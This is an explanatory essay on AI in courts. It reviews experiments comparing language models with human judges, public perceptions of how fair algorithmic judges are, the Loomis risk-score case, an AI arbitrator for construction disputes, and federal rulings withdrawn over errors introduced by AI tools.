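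Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it to consider sympathy, it still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped responding to the precedent. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and often should look beyond the formal rules, it still upheld the conviction, adding policy reasons. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version.

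Some newer models could read all the documents, and a few did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries removed the sympathetic details. That seems unlikely, because those details were in the briefs and agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

Twelve of their 14 further tests produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. The comparison with the students is a little misleading for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its reported distance from the judges is almost exactly what it would be if the model always followed the precedent, so it probably followed precedent much more often than the students did.

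### A car accident and a cap on damages

Because war crimes appeals are not typical work for US federal judges, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann about an ordinary car accident. In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a badly injured passenger's claim against the driver. A court had set her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so she would receive $500,000 more under Nebraska law.

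The right answer depended on where the court was. A Wyoming court had to follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves more room for judgment. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct answer under that standard. They varied the court's location, the accident's location and which of the two people was more sympathetic, which produced eight versions.

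The judges followed the law in 52% of cases. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5, which followed the law in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law 100% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so only 50% of the time, because it applied the law of the state where the two people lived even in Wyoming, where that was always wrong.

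The judges followed the law in about half the cases, and the law made almost no difference to how often they capped the passenger's damages. Based on the reported percentages, they applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law called for it and in 10 of the 33 where it did not. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Courts have often been hostile to such caps, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down.

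Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was an error. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas law on the reasonable ground that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If such decisions were legitimate, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks.

That defense does not work for Wyoming's rule, which required judges to apply Kansas law when the accident happened in Kansas. Only a third of them did so when the passenger was the more sympathetic party.

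### Whether following the law makes a better judge

Formalists think judges should decide cases by applying legal rules and precedents, so for them GPT-5's result is plainly better. In their view, two passengers with the same injuries should get the same damages, and if a cap is unjust, legislators should repeal it.

According to Posner and Saran, Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions found that a statistical model could reduce the jailing rate by 41.9% without any increase in crime. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. The model had the advantage of a single, measurable goal, which few areas of law provide.

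Realists reply that legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges sometimes have to depart from a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result. Judges also disagree, which lets the law develop, while a single model deciding thousands of cases would apply one view everywhere. Posner and Saran lean toward the realist view. They also argue that GPT-4o must have been worse than the judges because it decided like a law student, and nobody thinks students make better judges.

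The comparison with students is weak. Students lack experience with witnesses, settlements and courtroom procedure, but the experiment tested none of these. They could still be better than judges at applying a precedent to agreed facts, the only skill it tested.

The realists' broader argument is better, but the judges' written reasons undermine it. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, and those in the car accident experiment rarely mentioned the effect of the cap. If a judge departs from a rule openly, the losing side can appeal and other courts can consider the argument, but neither can respond to a reason the judge hides. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. That was a much better way to deal with an unjust cap than quietly choosing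 Nebraska law.

For legal calculations, the formalists are mostly right. A tax bill or a release date should not depend on whether an official likes the person. Posner and Saran themselves suggest that AI could decide low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, as long as human judges can review the results. But applying a rule mechanically can produce an unjust result when the rule or the facts are wrong, as in Robodebt, so someone must be able to hear objections to either.

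### When the law leaves a choice

GPT-5 earned its perfect score on eight versions of one legal problem, with briefs that set out the arguments for both sides. Its answers were stable across 200 runs, but those runs are not equivalent to 200 judges or 200 different cases. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with real decisions in eight federal appeals. Asked whether a legal text was ambiguous, the model disagreed with the court in half of the cases. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a disagreement does not prove that the court was right. Still, the study is a useful contrast with the GPT-5 experiment, in which the researchers chose the correct answer in advance.

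Different models also give different answers when the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side would be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice, not rulings, but a court that bought one would also get its approach to contracts, probably without realizing it.

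Irrelevant personal details can also affect the results. *LLMs on Trial* (2026) tested 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts, changing details to see whether the outcome changed. It found widespread inconsistency and bias. *JustEva* (2025), which presents a toolkit for similar tests, also found significant fairness problems. These findings do not necessarily contradict the car accident experiment, because a defendant's background can affect a model's decision in one dispute even if another kind of sympathy has no effect in a different one. A court would therefore need to test a model on the kinds of cases the court hears.

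In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpreting a disputed word. Models have improved quickly, and *Silicon Formalism* found the newest ones far more reliable than most of their predecessors. But where the law leaves a real choice, someone still has to decide whose values a model should apply, however capable it is.

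### How fair people think a robot judge is

An accurate judge may still lose the public's trust. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people see an algorithm as a fair judge.

In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man named John who lost a legal decision. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, was denied bail on a marijuana charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

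The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all three cases, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human judge. The gap was largest for sentencing, but its variation between cases could easily be due to chance. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. People rated an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence as fairer than a human who refused him a refund, perhaps because they thought he deserved the refund.

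A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. Giving John a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points on average, and giving him reasoning he could check raised it by 0.30.

The gains from a hearing and from understandable reasoning add up to roughly the size of the gap, so an algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting." But these features helped human judges at least as much, so the gap remained when human and AI judges offered the same procedure. Offsetting is most useful where people now get no hearing because a hearing before a human would cost too much, as in many small tax or benefit disputes.

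The experiment measured how people reacted to being told that the reasoning was easy to follow, but it gave them no explanation to check. An agency could therefore improve its ratings with a clear flowchart that contained the wrong rule.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to people's preference for the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the researchers did not vary the beliefs. If the estimates are roughly right, people might accept algorithms more readily once they see good evidence of accuracy.

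The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, and so can never reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument. The experiments weaken this claim, since a hearing before an algorithm raised fairness ratings. But the participants only read about John's hearing. Someone who has just lost her own benefits after talking to a computer might feel differently, so a study of real claimants would be much more convincing.

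### The effect of a brief human review

Most proposals for AI in court keep a human judge. Two newer experiments with 7,651 participants compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who made the final decision after considering an algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the human eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but rated combined decisions much like human ones.

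This result favors courts that want to use AI, but it also suggests that public acceptance is a poor safeguard. A human who approves everything may reassure people without correcting any errors, a risk Chen and colleagues call "human-washing." The experiments on reviewers showed that people often fail to improve a system's results, and the public apparently does not penalize a court for weak review.

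Courts and agencies should therefore report what their reviewers do, such as how long they spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch, and should not use a satisfaction survey as evidence that the review works.

### Acceptance of calculations

Few experiments separate a legal calculation from a decision that requires judgment. The camera refund case comes closest, because John and the seller agreed on the rule and disputed only the facts. But someone still had to judge whether the smudge on the lens discolored the photos. None of the experiments described here asked people whether they would accept a computer's answer when everyone agreed on the facts and the formula.

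*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people are more supportive of AI when it seems to assist human abilities and more skeptical when it seems to replace judgment. In a German survey of 71 uses of AI, people considered deciding legal cases very risky and of limited benefit to society. Neither result shows how people feel about software that calculates tax brackets or release dates, which many people already trust without thinking of it as AI.

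Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about two uses of generative AI. One is a chatbot that gives legal advice. The other, which they call mediation, is a tool that replaces a human judge and proposes how to settle a dispute. Participants described a wide range of expected risks and benefits and how they weighed them. The researchers argue that regulators should take such views into account, since experts and companies now do most of the risk assessment. The study did not compare AI with a human judge, so it cannot show how large the fairness gap is in Germany. It also did not cover legal calculations.

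Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could show some people the divorced American parent's $3,948 tax bill and say that an official, a rule-based program or a language model had calculated it. Other participants could read about the same three decision-makers deciding whether to waive a penalty for an honest mistake. If the gap appeared only for the penalty, agencies would have a good reason to automate the bill and leave the waiver to a person.

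### What judges may do with a risk score

American judges have used statistical scores for years. The leading case on their use in sentencing is still *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that Green criticized. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk. The report came from COMPAS, a program that uses a person's record and interview answers to estimate their risk of committing another crime.

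Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described groups of similar people instead of him, and that it took gender into account. The court rejected his claim that using the score violated his right to due process, because he could check the answers and public records that went into it and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

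The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may consider it along with other evidence, for example when deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. She must also explain which other factors support the sentence. The report must warn her that the method is secret, the score relies on group data, and some studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

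These limits are less strict than they sound. A score that suggests someone is too dangerous for supervision in the community will usually make a judge more likely to choose prison, and no one can tell from her written reasons how much it influenced her. The written warning is weak protection for the same reason as the jury instruction proposed in the previous section. Letting Loomis's expert test the program would have been more useful than telling the judge that nobody could see how it worked.

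The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. That ruling concerned a statistical score that predicts behavior. Its reasoning about secrecy should not automatically apply to a program that calculates a sentence or a release date, because that calculation has a correct answer, which the prisoner should be able to check in full.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration, in which parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper. The system summarizes each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award. Both parties must agree to use the system.

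The association's president is Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan. Her work there included reviewing complaints that lower court judges had failed to consider key evidence, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Letting parties correct the summary is a good response to that problem because each side can notice a missed argument before the decision, and the human arbitrator has something specific to check.

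Construction disputes are a sensible place to start. They often involve contracts, invoices and delivery dates, and many of the parties are businesses that can judge whether a cheaper procedure is worth the risk. Consent from two building companies with lawyers is much more meaningful than consent from a customer whose online store put an arbitration clause in its terms of sale, which is how John ended up in arbitration over his camera in the *Robot Court* experiment.

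Careful human review is more important here than in a trial court, because US courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include an ordinary mistake of law. If the arbitrator approves a draft that misreads the contract, the losing company may have to accept the award.

To show that its review works, the association could publish how often arbitrators change the drafts and how often a second arbitrator who hasn't seen the draft reaches the same result.

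### Judges' own use of AI

Courts elsewhere have adopted AI on a large scale, though mostly to support judges. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) compare Brazil, China and the United States, and describe Brazil as a leader, partly because it has one of the highest rates of litigation in the world. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge, though the country is often cited as having one, and Chen and colleagues mention its plan to let AI decide claims under €7,000.

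Surveys suggest that most federal judges in the United States use AI tools, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Using a tool can mean anything from searching for cases to drafting an opinion, so this finding does not show how many judges let AI influence the outcome of a case.

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained invented quotations and misstated outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programs named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October. Xira recounts that a law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk in Wingate's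 had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review was complete.

Wingate now has the cited cases printed out for checking. This is slow, but it forces someone to confirm that each case exists. That person would also have to read the cases to catch any that the draft described incorrectly.

The lawyers in both cases had the time and the incentive to read the rulings closely. A person appealing a benefit decision without a lawyer might not notice an invented quotation, or might assume the judge was right. Appeals therefore can't be the main protection against AI errors, whether in judges' rulings or in agencies' decisions.

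The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025. It allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases, and recommends that they verify its output. The guidance is sensible but limited, because legal research is hard to separate from deciding. If a clerk's AI search misses the one precedent that favors a prisoner, the judge may decide the case wrongly even though the judge didn't delegate the decision to AI.

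Scher also argues that a judge who asks a chatbot to interpret a disputed text may break rules of judicial ethics. These rules generally forbid a judge to discuss a case privately with an outsider, because the parties can't respond to what the outsider says. Judges may overlook how using a chatbot differs from looking up a word in a dictionary, which the rules allow. A dictionary gives every reader the same definition, while a chatbot's answer depends on how the judge phrases the question and may change the next day.

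A simple solution would be for judges to disclose any AI answer that might affect the result, along with the question they asked, and let both sides comment before the ruling. They would not need to do this for spelling corrections, or for a search that only finds cases, since the parties can read those cases. For a calculation, such as interest on an unpaid debt, the judge should disclose the inputs and the formula. Either side could then check the figure in a few minutes, so it would hardly matter whether the judge had used a language model or a calculator.
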